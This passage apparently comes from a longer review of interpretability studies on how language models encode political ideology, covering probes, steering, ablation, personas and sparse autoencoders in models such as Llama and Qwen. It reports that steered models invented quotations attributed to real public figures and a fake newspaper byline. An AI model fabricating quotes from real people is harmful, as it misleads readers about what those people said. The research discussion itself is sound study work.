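### Other countries and languages

Kim and colleagues applied their American probes to 411 political parties outside the United States, using Llama 2 and prompts about an unnamed lawmaker from each party. The probes' predictions had an overall rank correlation of 0.531 with the parties' left–right positions. The correlation was 0.92 for New Zealand, 0.88 for Canada and 0.85 for the United Kingdom, but weak or negative in some other countries. The high figures call for some caution because each is based on only one country's parties, but the pattern suggests that the American left–right axis applies best to English-speaking countries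 with similar political arguments.

A poor result might only mean that the American direction does not fit another country. Nourji therefore trained new probes on 695 members of the European Parliament who served between 1999 and 2004, using scores based on their votes.

| Model | Congress, 2019–2021 | Congress, 1999–2005 | European Parliament, 1999–2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.854 | 0.828 to 0.839 | 0.415 |
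| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.881 | 0.866 to 0.874 | 0.667 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.833 | 0.798 to 0.813 | 0.458 |

The probes did well on members of Congress but much worse on European members from the same years, so the age of the data can't explain the gap. The models may have been trained on less text about most European members, much of it in languages other than English. The main division in European votes may also differ from the American one.

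Nourji found that the heads that best predicted American ideology were largely the ones that best predicted European ideology. The two rankings correlated at 0.85 to 0.92, compared with 0.48 to 0.62 when one of the rankings came from the backwards-spelling task. This is good evidence that the models process American and European ideology in similar places, but not that they use the same direction for both, because one head can hold many directions. Applying the American weights to the European members would test whether the direction is shared.

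Models' political answers also vary with the language of the question. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, gave the Political Compass, an online quiz with 62 statements, to seven open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters in 14 languages. The larger models gave more left-wing and libertarian answers, especially in English, but their answers in Turkish and Slovenian tended to be closer to the centre. In Aya Expanse 32B, a model built for multilingual use, answers differed significantly between languages in 53 of the 91 language pairs on the social axis and 44 on the economic axis. Gurgurov and colleagues also steered answers in five languages, using directions they computed by subtracting the average activations for opposing answers.

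These differences in answers could come from the quiz as much as from the models. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), which covers eight open models and again 14 languages, reports that the wording of the instructions and the format of the answers also shift the results. It concludes that such tests don't reveal a hidden internal ideology. At the least, a single left–right score from English prompts is a poor summary of a multilingual model's answers.

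### Splitting left and right into four dimensions

Even within one country, "left" and "right" combine opinions that needn't go together. A libertarian may want both free markets and legal abortion. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, divided the axis into four, following an online quiz called 8values:

- economic: equality or markets
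- diplomatic: global cooperation or the nation
- civil: liberty or authority
- social: progress or tradition

They had GPT-4o write a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement about each of 970 news headlines, and used the statements to find directions in eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Linear probes identified the leaning of new statements with 92% to 96% accuracy, depending on the model. Probes trained on a single left–right axis also did well on these statements, but were less accurate than the separate probes on statements based on two political quizzes. This suggests that the single axis fits the kind of statements it was trained on but misses distinctions needed to classify others.

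Hu and colleagues also compared the directions. In Llama 3 8B, the cosine between the directions for economic equality, a left-wing idea, and civil authority, a right-wing idea, was 0.85 in layer 8 and −0.17 by layer 28. They conclude that the model fails to distinguish the two ideas in earlier layers but separates them in later ones.

Hu and colleagues found these directions with principal component analysis, which yields a line but doesn't determine which end of it is left. Researchers have to decide that from labelled examples, and in early layers the left and right statements almost completely overlap. The early-layer cosine of 0.85 may therefore show only that the two lines are nearly parallel. The low cosine in layer 28 is more informative, because the model clearly separates left from right there. It means that pushing the model towards economic equality should barely move it along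 the civil axis.

But the four dimensions come from the quiz, and the study doesn't show that the model divides politics the same way. Zhang, Yang and colleagues report in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* that training a model further on one political topic also changes its stance on others. A general left–right direction may well exist alongside more specific ones.

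In one of their steering tests, Hu and colleagues looked at the words Mistral 7B was closest to producing at each layer when judging whether higher taxes on the rich are good for society. When they steered the model to the right, "negative" became the leading candidate in the later layers. In the last two layers, "subject" replaced it, probably as the start of an answer calling the question subjective. They take this as a sign that a model's answer can differ from its internal state. Because the researchers had introduced the right-wing leaning themselves, the result shows that late layers can override a leaning, but not how often models have one without steering.

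### Personas that rearrange the axes

A fixed direction is useful only if it means the same thing in different contexts. Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, tested this by telling models, mainly Llama 3.1 8B, to respond as an American liberal Democrat or an American conservative Republican. For each persona, they recomputed 33 axes, built from antonyms using Kozlowski and Boutyline's method, as well as the positions of 9,493 common words.

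When the model had no instruction, a word's position on the liberal–conservative axis was almost uncorrelated with its position on the good–bad axis (a correlation of 0.02). Words nearer to "liberal" were also nearer to "good" under the liberal persona (0.75), as were words nearer to "conservative" under the conservative persona (0.79). Axes that seem descriptive also changed. "Hard" leaned towards "good" under the conservative persona (a cosine of 0.29) but not under the liberal one.

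This partly answers the question of whose opinion determines where a word like "socialism" lies on an evaluative axis. Its position depends on whose perspective the prompt calls for, and a short instruction is enough to change it. Without an instruction, "liberal" and "good" are unrelated in the model's geometry, but the model still tends to endorse liberal positions when asked about them. A neutral relation between two axes therefore does not guarantee neutral answers.

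The changes match real partisan language fairly well. Kozlowski and colleagues trained separate word2vec embeddings on liberal and conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails, and computed how the cosines between the axes differed between the two. These differences correlated at 0.64, on average, with the differences between the two personas in eight models. The personas differ in degree, and most of the geometry stays the same. For example, "lawyer" remains close to "attorney" under both. Kozlowski and colleagues read the activations at the last token of the prompt, and the differences between personas were about half as large when they averaged over the whole prompt.

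The new geometry also affected the models' judgments. Steering along one axis shifted ratings on another, and these shifts correlated more strongly with the cosines between the axes under the current persona (0.59 for the liberal persona and 0.74 for the conservative one) than with those under the opposite persona (0.44 and 0.57).

Kozlowski and colleagues also trained probes to detect whether an action is morally acceptable, using uncontroversial examples and no persona in the prompt. They then applied the probes to disputed actions that conservatives tend to approve of, this time with a liberal or conservative persona. Depending on the type of probe, the median probability of "acceptable" was 3% to 21% under the liberal persona and 67% to 97% under the conservative one. The probes remained accurate on ordinary moral questions, so a researcher who checked them only on those would have missed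 this shift.

### Directions that shift during a conversation

Even without an explicit persona, the meaning of a direction can change during a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained probes on Gemma 3 27B to separate true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. They then replayed conversations in which an AI gradually came to claim that it was conscious or had spiritual powers. By the end, false answers about the subject of the conversation scored as more factual than true ones. Scores for answers to general science questions stayed roughly the same.

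In another test, the model read a script in which two AIs argued about whether they were conscious. The probe's readings swung back and forth depending on which side the model was playing. Science-fiction stories with similar content shifted the readings much less. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the activations adapt to the role the model is playing, and they caution against treating the shifts as changes of belief.

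They didn't test political directions, but the swings resemble those in Kim's essays, where the predicted slant also followed the side the text was presenting. A reading from the middle of an argument is therefore weak evidence of how the model would answer a plain question. Lampinen and colleagues also found that steering with the same direction at different points in a conversation could have opposite effects on the answer.

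These shifts may be larger in bigger models. They were weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and almost absent in the 4-billion one. However, an explicit persona changed the geometry even in the 4-billion version. The changes were similar across all eight models that Kozlowski and colleagues tested, the largest of which has 70 billion parameters, with an average correlation of 0.84 between pairs of models. The probes for DW-NOMINATE scores come only from models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, released between 2023 and 2024. It is still unknown whether a larger model would order politicians more finely within each party, or rearrange them more readily to suit the conversation.

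## Encoded or used: whether a readable direction affects what the model writes

A model encodes information if a probe can read it from the activations, and uses the information if changing it there changes the output. A model can encode information without using it, or use information that a probe cannot read.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies image models that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the activations at the objects with those from another image changed the model's answer, even though a probe could read little of the count from them. In the last layer, a probe could read the count from the activations at the objects, but replacing them no longer changed the answer.

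### Evidence for encoding and evidence for use

The evidence for encoding is a probe that works on new examples and clearly beats a control. A flexible probe can succeed by memorising, so researchers sometimes also train it on a control task in which every word has a fixed but random label. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes a case where accuracy was 97.5% on the real task and 91.9% on the control. Those accuracies are close, but a measure of how hard the labels were to learn was 85 kilobits for the real task and 470 for the control.

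Showing that a model uses a direction requires changing its activations. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) starts with a task that the model does well and could only do using particular information. If the model relies on a particular encoding of that information, removing the encoding should make it worse at the task. For partisanship, one such task is identifying the party of the politician who wrote a tweet. If accuracy fell to chance when a researcher removed a partisan direction, but not when she removed a random one, the model would be using the partisan direction to identify the party. A separate test would be needed to show whether the model also uses that direction when it writes about taxes.

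### A partisan direction in Llama 3.1

In *The Amplifying Mirror*, the political scientist Wendy Tam looked for both kinds of evidence in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an aligned model. Her data were 190,491 tweets that members of Congress posted between 2016 and 2023. When she asked the model which party a tweet's author belonged to, it answered correctly 64.4% of the time. She then recorded the activation at each tweet's last token in all 32 layers and trained a probe for each layer to predict the party.

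She measured the probes' success by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen Republican tweet gets a more Republican score than a randomly chosen Democratic one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC was between 0.53 and 0.70 in the first five layers, passed 0.92 by layer 14 and then rose slowly to about 0.945.

Tam chose layer 18 for her experiments because the signal was already stable there and enough layers remained to act on a change. The probe's cross-validated AUC at this layer, measured on tweets held out of training, is 0.935. Projecting the tweets onto the final probe's weights gives a higher AUC, 0.945, probably because the probe had been trained on those tweets. The lower figure is the better estimate, and her follow-up paper, *The Neutral Mask* (2026), quotes it.

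The probe's AUC of 0.935 and the model's accuracy of 64.4% are on different scales. The average scores of the two parties' tweets were 1.94 standard deviations apart, so if the scores followed bell curves of equal width, the probe would classify about 83% of tweets correctly, which is still much better than 64.4%. However, the probe was trained on a huge number of labelled tweets, while the model answered without any. The paper also doesn't say whether the cross-validation kept each politician's tweets together. If it didn't, the probe could have learned some politicians' favourite phrases.

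Tam concludes that the model encodes more about party than its answers reveal, which seems right. She adds that the model uses this information implicitly, in its framing, tone and choice of sources. The difference between what a probe detects and what the model answers can't show that, because it would be the same if the extra information had no effect on what the model writes.

She also tried a simpler direction, the average activation for Republican tweets minus the average for Democratic ones. Its AUC was only 0.715, and she takes the difference as a sign that the partisan representation has more than one dimension. It may well have, but a single dimension could produce the same difference. Here are four tweets with two invented numbers each:

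| Tweet | First number | Second number | First minus second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican, on farming | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Democrat, on farming | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Republican, on housing | −2 | −3 | 1 |
| Democrat, on housing | −4 | −3 | −1 |

The Republican average is (1, 0) and the Democratic average is (−1, 0), so a probe along the difference between them, (2, 0), uses only the first number. By that number, the Republican tweet on housing ranks as less Republican than the Democratic tweet on farming, and the AUC is 0.75. A probe that subtracts the second number from the first also uses only one direction, (1, −1), but it cancels out the subject and has an AUC of 1.

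Tam then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many narrower features, to see what her direction consisted of. Five of the ten features with the largest weights were active almost only on one party's tweets. One was active on Democratic tweets about voting rights, and another on Republican attacks on the administration over tax collection, immigration and energy. The direction therefore partly reflects which subjects each party raises, a problem phrase counts also have. A feature's alignment with a direction also doesn't show that the feature affects the output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tests this distinction for a truthfulness probe.

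### Steering and ablation on 150 prompts

To test whether the model used the probe's direction, Tam had it complete 150 prompts on contested issues while she pushed the activations at layer 18 to the left or right along that direction. The pushes were 15% to 30% of the activation's length. In other runs, she ablated the direction, removing the part of the activation that lay along it.

Pushing the model left or right sometimes reversed its stance. When pushed left, it wrote that Medicare for All would be a fairer and more effective way to provide health care, but when pushed right, it called the policy "a nightmare for taxpayers". In other cases, the style changed more than the position. The model called Bernie Sanders "a champion of the working class" under one push and "the radical left" under the other.

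The model also invented quotations from real people. Even the weakest push to the right produced a quotation in which Republican congressman Mo Brooks predicts a tax increase of 20–30%. Pushes to the left produced statements attributed to Anthony Fauci and other public health figures.

Steering also changed the model's answers to some questions with no explicit political content. Asked for the best places to move to, the model recommended Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when steered left, and cities including Oklahoma City, Omaha and Tulsa when steered right. Its advice on cars and home energy showed no clear partisan difference.

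These results are good evidence that the direction can affect open-ended text, but two of the five contested prompts that the paper prints in full don't fit the expected pattern. The model produced text against repealing Obamacare whether it was pushed left or right. For "Packing the Supreme Court would be", the push to the left produced a warning against enlarging the court, attributed to Barack Obama. The push to the right produced "a power grab by Trump" and an argument that Congress could lawfully add seats. This is close to the reverse of what one would expect, since mainly Democrats wanted to enlarge the court.

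Tam describes the changes as systematic but doesn't report how many of the 150 completions changed as expected. She also doesn't report a control with random pushes of the same size, which matters because disturbing the model in any direction may cause some of the strange output. For example, one ablated completion included an invented newspaper byline, although ablation doesn't push towards either party.

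### The lean that remained after ablation

Ablation didn't reliably produce neutral text. The model completed the Sanders prompt with a bland biographical sentence, but it described Medicare for All as "a step back for patient care and physician autonomy", a conservative framing. Its completion about repealing Obamacare included a warning of a public health crisis. Tam offers three explanations, which could all be true.

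The model might lean left, because of its training text or the preferences of the people who rated its answers during alignment. This lean could be spread throughout the parameters, so removing one direction would not remove it. A left lean could explain the Obamacare completion but not the conservative completion about Medicare for All.

Partisanship might also occupy several directions, and ablation removed only one of them. That would fit the six or more dimensions that Hofmann and colleagues found in BERT. The four-tweet example shows that ablation can fail even without extra dimensions. Removing the direction (1, −1) changes the Republican average from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5) and the Democratic average from (−1, 0) to (−0.5, −0.5). The gap in the first number only shrinks from 2 to 1, so any later layer that uses that number still gets half of the original party difference.

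Her remaining explanation is that later layers rebuild the partisan signal from other copies of it. Training new probes on those layers after the ablation could test this. A new probe at layer 18 would show how much party information the ablation left there.

The lean may also come from the prompt itself. A sentence that begins "Packing the Supreme Court would be" calls for a verdict, and most verdicts favour one side, so even a model with no information about parties could produce a completion that leans. The printed examples don't include the model's completions without steering, so readers can't tell whether ablation reduced the lean, increased it or left it unchanged.

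### Classifying, voting and rewriting

If a model uses a single partisan direction for political tasks in general, steering along that direction should affect all of them. Zhang's classification and voting tasks test this, as does a third task in which the model rewrites slanted text neutrally.

GPT-4o mini wrote the 240 statements in the classification task in the names of 40 members of Congress. The table shows how the average label correlated with the steering strength, which Zhang set at seven levels from left to right. A negative correlation means that steering the model left made it call more statements conservative.

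| Model | 8 heads steered | 16 heads | 32 heads | 64 heads | 96 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | −0.98 | −0.99 | −0.97 | −0.72 | −0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.43 | −0.55 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.67 | 0.35 | −0.99 | −0.91 | −0.81 |

Each correlation comes from only seven averages, so it has to exceed about 0.75 in size before chance is unlikely to explain it. All the correlations that pass this threshold are negative in Llama 2 and Qwen, and positive in Llama 3.1. The apparent reversal in Llama 3.1 with 32 heads could therefore be noise, but the difference between the models probably isn't. These correlations measure how steadily the labels changed, not how much.

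In Llama 2 and Qwen, steering may change the point of view the model classifies from, as Zhang suggests. In Llama 3.1, steering might just make the word "liberal" or "conservative" a more likely answer. Either way, the classification depends on the direction, but a researcher couldn't predict from the probe which way the labels would move.

Simulated voting was harder to change. When the prompt specified a liberal voter, all three models chose Joe Biden over Donald Trump almost regardless of steering. When it specified a conservative voter, steering shifted Llama 3.1's choices in the expected direction and hardly changed Qwen's, while steering Llama 2 to the right made it more likely to choose Biden.

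Zhang suggests that the model may choose a candidate using representations other than the ideology direction, or that alignment training may make it resistant to steering. A 2026 thesis by Zhang adds that the instruction to answer as a liberal or a conservative may already fix the model's state too firmly for steering to change it. This seems the simplest explanation for the results on the liberal prompts, since those prompts nearly state the answer. A fairer test would describe a voter whose choice is uncertain.

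The rewriting task is the most relevant to output neutrality. Zhang told Llama 2 to rewrite the 240 statements without political bias, and GPT-5 rated the results. The rewrites became more liberal or more conservative depending on which way Zhang steered the model. For a statement about transgender students and privacy, the unsteered model produced a balanced rewrite, and steering left added a reference to "systemic oppression". Steering can therefore override an explicit instruction to be neutral. But Zhang used a steering strength here that Zhang avoided in the voting task because it often made the text incoherent, as it did in the conservative rewrite of the statement about transgender students.

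The thesis also applied the text-based probe to images in Qwen3-VL, a model that processes both text and images. The probe's average score for a politician's official portrait correlated at 0.54 with the politician's DW-NOMINATE score. This is further evidence of encoding, though the model may have recognised some of the faces, as Zhang acknowledges, and may also have picked up on gender, since the gender balance differs between the parties. The evidence of use in images comes from a few pictures generated by another model, Janus-Pro. Pushing that model to the left gave "a politician" a softer expression, and pushing it to the right gave a stiffer posture.

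### The best direction for reading is not the best for steering

Both Tam and Zhang steered with directions that they had trained for prediction. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested whether this is a good choice. They studied truthfulness and sentiment in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. Instead of comparing just two directions, they tried a whole range:

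w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ, scaled to length 1

Here Δμ is the difference between the average activations of the two classes, such as positive and negative reviews. Σ is a matrix that measures how the activations vary within each class, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is small, the formula gives little weight to directions in which texts of the same class vary a lot, just as the probe for the four tweets cancelled out the subject. When λ is very large, w is practically Δμ.

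A stronger push usually has a larger effect, so Sadeghi and Becker compared directions at push strengths that produced equal side effects. They measured side effects by how much a push changed the model's next-word predictions on unrelated Wikipedia sentences. The best directions for reading had AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the simple difference. Steering worked best with directions closer to the simple difference. For truthfulness, the best probe direction moved the model's preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the simple difference did.

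The four tweets show how this can happen. Adding (2, 0) to the Democratic tweet on farming gives exactly the Republican tweet on farming. Adding the probe's direction, (1, −1), raises the first number but also lowers the second, which has to do with the subject, so part of the change is unrelated to party.

For sentiment, the best probe directions initially steered about as well as the simple difference, and directions in between did 27% to 56% better. But these tests used different texts for reading and steering. When Sadeghi and Becker matched the texts, the advantage of the in-between directions disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. The best directions for reading and steering still differed in all six combinations of model and concept, and in 59 of 60 combinations when they varied the layer. So the best direction for steering is uncertain, but the finding that it differs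 from the best direction for reading is well supported for these two concepts.

Nobody has shown that partisanship behaves the same way. Sadeghi and Becker note that their results concern directions from this formula, not trained probes like Tam's. Still, Tam's simple party difference, which had an AUC of 0.715, might steer better than the probe she used. Weak steering with a probe's direction, as in Zhang's voting task, is also poor evidence that a model doesn't use the information.

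Steering directions also transferred less well between models than probes did. A probe that the researchers translated from one model to another kept 81% to 91% of its above-chance performance, while a translated simple difference had 44% to 93% of the steering effect of the target model's own simple difference. Some of the loss may come from the translation, but similar probe results in two models are still a weak reason to expect steering to work similarly in both.

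### Do association scores predict what applications do?

Researchers had a similar argument about word embeddings before anyone steered chatbots. Many had used the WEAT to judge whether they had removed bias from an embedding, and assumed that systems built on an embedding with a lower score would be fairer. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020) tested this assumption.

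The researchers made embeddings more or less biased, either by removing sentences from the training text or by moving the finished vectors. They then used the embeddings in two kinds of application. One worked out whom a pronoun refers to, and they checked whether it made more mistakes when a woman had a stereotypically male job. The other detected hate speech, and they compared its performance on tweets about different groups. Across English and Spanish, they found no reliable correlation between the embeddings' WEAT scores and the applications' bias. The clearest exception was a moderate correlation in the pronoun task with word2vec embeddings. They concluded that the WEAT is still useful for describing human texts but shouldn't be used to measure bias in a model.

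In *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, Katô and Miyao (2024) objected that the two measurements often concerned different biases. For instance, a WEAT about mathematics and the arts doesn't necessarily predict mistakes about doctors and secretaries. Katô and Miyao repeated the English experiment with 45 embeddings and took the words for the association test from the data used to test the application.

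For pronouns, the rank correlations with the WEAT rose from between −0.22 and 0.11 with the original word lists to between 0.83 and 0.91 with matching words. For hate speech, they remained weak even with matching words, between −0.23 and 0.33.

Katô and Miyao also used expanded versions of the new lists to make the embeddings more or less biased, so they now altered the job words on which the pronoun system depended. Changing those words' associations changed the system's mistakes, so the high correlation is evidence that the system used them. The WEAT still can't replace testing the system, because even an embedding with a WEAT score of 0 produced a performance gap of about 0.1 between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences.

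Katô and Miyao suggest that the hate speech results differ because a hateful word doesn't by itself make a tweet hate speech. A pronoun system can link "she" to "secretary" almost directly from their vectors, but a hate speech detector has to consider the whole tweet. By the same reasoning, the position of "death tax" on a partisan axis might predict which of two names for the tax a model uses. It would be much worse at predicting whether an essay about the tax is fair, because fairness also depends on the facts and arguments the model includes.

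### What steering shows about unsteered answers

If pushing a model's activations along a direction changes its text consistently, and pushes of the same size in random directions don't, then the later layers respond to that direction. This is evidence of cause and effect, but it doesn't show how far the activations normally move along the direction or whether the model's ordinary answers lean to one side.

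Suppose Republican tweets average 1 on a partisan axis and Democratic tweets average −1, while a plain question about the estate tax produces an activation at 0.1. If pushing the activation to 8 turns the answer into a campaign speech, we still learn very little about the effect of 0.1. Tam reports the size of her pushes as a share of the activation's length but measures the gap between the parties in standard deviations, so readers can't tell whether her pushes were within the normal range.

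A more realistic test would use values that occur naturally. A researcher could ask the same question once with "estate tax" and once with "death tax", and record where the model's activations fall on the axis each time. She would then rerun the "estate tax" version with the activations moved to the "death tax" position on that axis. If the answer changed as it does when the wording changes, the direction would account for at least part of the wording's effect.

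A model can also use partisan information without being biased, for example to write a speech for a conservative senator. Being able to write for either party doesn't imply that the model favors one when the prompt doesn't ask it to. Steering to the right may work by making the model continue the text as a conservative speaker would. The invented quotations and bylines in Tam's experiment fit this interpretation.

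Tam also argues that the model infers its user's politics and adjusts its answers to match. Her experiments varied the activations but not the user, so they show a way this could happen but not whether it does. To test the claim, one could ask the model the same question in conversations with apparently liberal or conservative users. If the answers differed, and ablating the direction made them more similar, the direction would be part of the cause.

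Failed steering is also hard to interpret. The direction may steer poorly, the prompt may already determine the answer, or the model may hold the same information elsewhere. Ablation comes closest to showing what a direction contributes to ordinary answers, provided that researchers compare the results with unsteered answers and with the effect of removing random directions. If ablation consistently moves the answers away from one party's position, the direction was contributing to a slant. If the answers don't move, there may be no slant, or it may come from something the ablation left in place. Training a new probe after the ablation helps check how much partisan information remains.

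## Partisan structure before and after alignment training

A chatbot that writes about abortion in balanced terms may have lost the partisan associations it learned from its training text, or it may still have them without expressing them. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam investigates this question in Llama 3.1 8B by comparing the aligned model with its base model. She concludes that alignment training left the partisan structure intact but stopped it from influencing the text the model writes.

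### The same prompts in both models

Tam gave both models 84 sentence openings. Some were about contested issues, such as "Medicare for All would", and others were about history, science or everyday matters such as cooking a steak. For each opening, she took one activation from layer 18 and projected it onto the partisan direction from her earlier study, where positive scores are Republican.

The base model often took sides. It wrote that Medicare for All would "be a disaster for the American people" and that abortion access should be "a right, not a privilege". When completing a sentence about the American Civil Liberties Union, it used "we", as if it were the organisation. The aligned model called abortion "a complex and sensitive topic" and set out arguments on each side. The two models gave much the same advice about steak.

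| Partisan score over 84 prompts | Base model | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | −0.500 | −0.011 |
| Highest | 1.253 | 0.388 |
| Mean | 0.101 | 0.169 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.07 |

The scores vary less in the aligned model. Part of the difference comes from one prompt, about the conservative Heritage Foundation, which scored 1.253 in the base model. Without it, the base model's standard deviation would be about 0.20, still nearly three times the aligned model's.

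Tam interprets this as alignment training compressing the partisan signal. But she trained the direction on the aligned model's activations, and it may track something else in the base model. She warns in a footnote that the base scores should not be read as partisan, because that would require a probe trained on the base model. The extremes do look partisan, since the Heritage Foundation scored highest and the ACLU lowest. Still, her results show only that activations vary less along this direction after alignment. They may vary less in every direction, and a comparison with random directions would test that.

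The format of the prompts could also explain the difference. Several of the aligned model's completions start the sentence again, and one contains a promise of "a neutral summary", as a chatbot's reply might. This suggests that Tam used the chat format for the aligned model, although she doesn't specify this in the paper. In that format, every prompt ends with the same marker, which opens the assistant's turn, while in plain text each prompt ends with its own last word. If Tam read the activation at the last token, as she did for the tweets, the chat format alone would make the scores more alike. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, acknowledge this confound in their comparison of a base and an aligned Qwen model.

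The aligned model's average of 0.169 is also odd, because it lies on the Republican side even though Tam judged all 84 completions neutral. Republican tweets in her data averaged 0.080 and Democratic ones −0.086. Taken at face value, the prompts for these neutral answers score as more Republican than the average Republican tweet.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

To find out what the scores consisted of, Tam again used a sparse autoencoder. An activation in this model has 4,096 numbers, and each number reflects many things at once. A sparse autoencoder tries to rewrite the activation h as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

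h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + ...

Each d is a fixed vector, called a feature, and each z is the strength of that feature in this activation. The vector b is the same for every activation. The autoencoder's encoder computes the strengths from h, and its decoder multiplies each feature by its strength and adds the results to b. Training adjusts both so that the sum is as close to h as possible while most of the strengths are zero.

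Tam's dictionary has 32,768 features. For each activation, the autoencoder keeps the 64 largest feature strengths and sets the rest to zero. Tam reports in *The Amplifying Mirror* that she first tried penalising large strengths instead, but that version used more than 27,000 features for an average activation, far too many to interpret.

The features come without labels, so researchers name them by looking at the texts in which they are strongest. After reading the top 30 tweets for each, Tam gave roughly these labels to the five one-party features from her earlier study:

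- attacks on the Biden administration
- progressive legislation
- Republican opposition
- crime and inflation
- social justice, including abortion and guns

At layer 18, a probe that used the dictionary's feature strengths had an AUC of 0.911, compared with 0.935 for a probe that used the activations themselves. Some partisan information is therefore in the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reproduce.

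### Five silent features

In the aligned model, all five policy features were zero on all 84 prompts. The aligned model used 244 different features across the prompts, compared with 706 in the base model. On a typical prompt, the two models shared only 18 of their 64 active features.

Tam's autoencoder sets every feature outside the top 64 to zero, so it can't distinguish a feature in 65th place from one that is completely absent. The policy features may therefore only have weakened, although Tam stresses that they were exactly zero.

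The contrast with the base model is also smaller than it sounds. In the base model, the feature for attacks on Biden was active on only one prompt, about the Heritage Foundation. The social justice feature was active on six, but three of those were about healthy breakfasts, retirement savings and buying a car. Neither feature was active on the Medicare prompt, which the base model completed with an attack on the Democrats. The inactivity of these features on a prompt is therefore weak evidence that the completion will be neutral.

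Alignment training did not disable the features either. They have the same identifying numbers as in *The Amplifying Mirror*, where Tam found them in the aligned model, so the autoencoder is apparently the same one. In that model they responded strongly to partisan tweets, though not to these 84 prompts.

A model retains the capacity for a representation if some texts make the feature's strength z large, but the representation is active only when z is above zero for the text the model is processing. When z is zero, the term zd is also zero, so the feature adds nothing to the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activation.

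Tam's results therefore support the view that the aligned model can still represent loaded connotations, but they don't show that these representations are active when it gives neutral answers. If anything, the results for these five features in layer 18 suggest that they are not. The evidence is limited because she took one activation per prompt, before the model had written its answer. Policy features might become active a few sentences into the answer, or in another layer.

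Tam also counts the policy features among the structure that survives alignment. But the feature vectors are part of the autoencoder, which she applied unchanged to both models, so they would be in its dictionary even if alignment training had erased all political information from the model.

### Where the Republican offset comes from

The autoencoder's sum lets one split the partisan score into parts. If w is the partisan direction, then

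h · w = b · w + [z₁(d₁ · w) + z₂(d₂ · w) + ...] + error

In the aligned model, the constant b contributes 0.114 to the average offset over the 84 prompts, the features 0.041 and the error 0.013. About two thirds of the offset is therefore the same for every prompt and can't reflect anything about a particular answer.

Tam explains the constant as the position of the average congressional tweet on the axis. This doesn't fit her figures, because the average must lie between the Republican tweets at 0.080 and the Democratic tweets at −0.086, and 0.114 does not. She may have measured the tweets from their own midpoint, in which case the party averages would be about 0.19 and 0.03, and the neutral prompts would fall between them. Either way, zero is not a reliable boundary between the parties for this kind of text. The constant is also identical for both models, so it can't explain why the aligned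 model's average is higher than the base model's.

The features mostly cancel out. On a typical prompt, about 34 push towards the Republican side, by 0.232 in total, and about 30 push the other way, by 0.191. Feature 32143 contributes the most to the remainder. It adds about 0.03, which is its average strength (1.2) times its dot product with the partisan direction (0.027).

The tweets in which this feature is strongest cover subjects as different as fentanyl and the withdrawal from Afghanistan, but they share a format of numbered points, cited sources and statistics. Of the 20 tweets in Tam's party count, 18 are Republican. The aligned model also tends to answer in numbered points, and the feature was the top contributor on every prompt except the one about steak. Tam concludes that the feature reflects a formal style that happened to be more common among Republicans in her data.

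The range of subjects makes this convincing, and it is a clear case of a partisan direction picking up writing style. Her figure of 79% for the feature's importance is less meaningful, because it is a share of the features' net contribution after opposing contributions cancel. The feature accounts for about 14% of the total push towards the Republican side. She also doesn't report the feature's strength in the base model, which would show whether alignment training increased it.

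Tam uses the neutral completions to question the left-leaning bias that other researchers have found in chatbots. Many of those studies make the model agree or disagree with a statement, which rules out a balanced answer. That format may explain some of the bias they found. But Rozado analysed free text and found that all the public chatbots he studied wrote more like Democratic members of Congress than like Republican ones.

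### Steering one feature at a time

Tam next tested whether the features could change what the models wrote. She scaled a feature's vector to length 1, multiplied it by a strength between −6 and 6, and added it to the activations at layer 18. She did this with two policy features, three style features and the full partisan direction on 12 prompts, which gave 360 completions per model.

Steering the base model with the feature for attacks on Biden, at strength 6, made it call federal diversity programmes "a joke". Without steering, it had called them "not only a good idea" but the law. The aligned model still described the programmes in neutral terms when steered.

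The other political examples that Tam prints are weaker. The base model called abortion access "a right, not a privilege" when the progressive feature was added, but it had used the same words without it. With the feature added, the aligned model wrote that diversity programmes address "historical and systemic barriers" facing marginalised groups. Tam acknowledges a subtle shift in framing here, which would not have occurred if the connection were completely severed.

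She also argues that the aligned model's representations still respond to steering, since each push moved the partisan score by the same amount in both models. But that result follows from geometry alone, as does the spillover between axes, and would occur even in a model trained without any political text.

### Is "severed" too strong?

In Tam's earlier study, steering the same aligned model along the full partisan direction did change its text, sometimes reversing its stance. So either the earlier steering was stronger, or single features work differently from the full direction.

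The pushes seem to have been about equally long. The earlier ones were 15% to 30% of the activation's length. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured an average activation length of about 35 in layer 19 of this model, so those pushes would have been roughly 5 to 10 units long, a range that includes a push of 6. The comparison is approximate because activations differ in length between tokens and layers.

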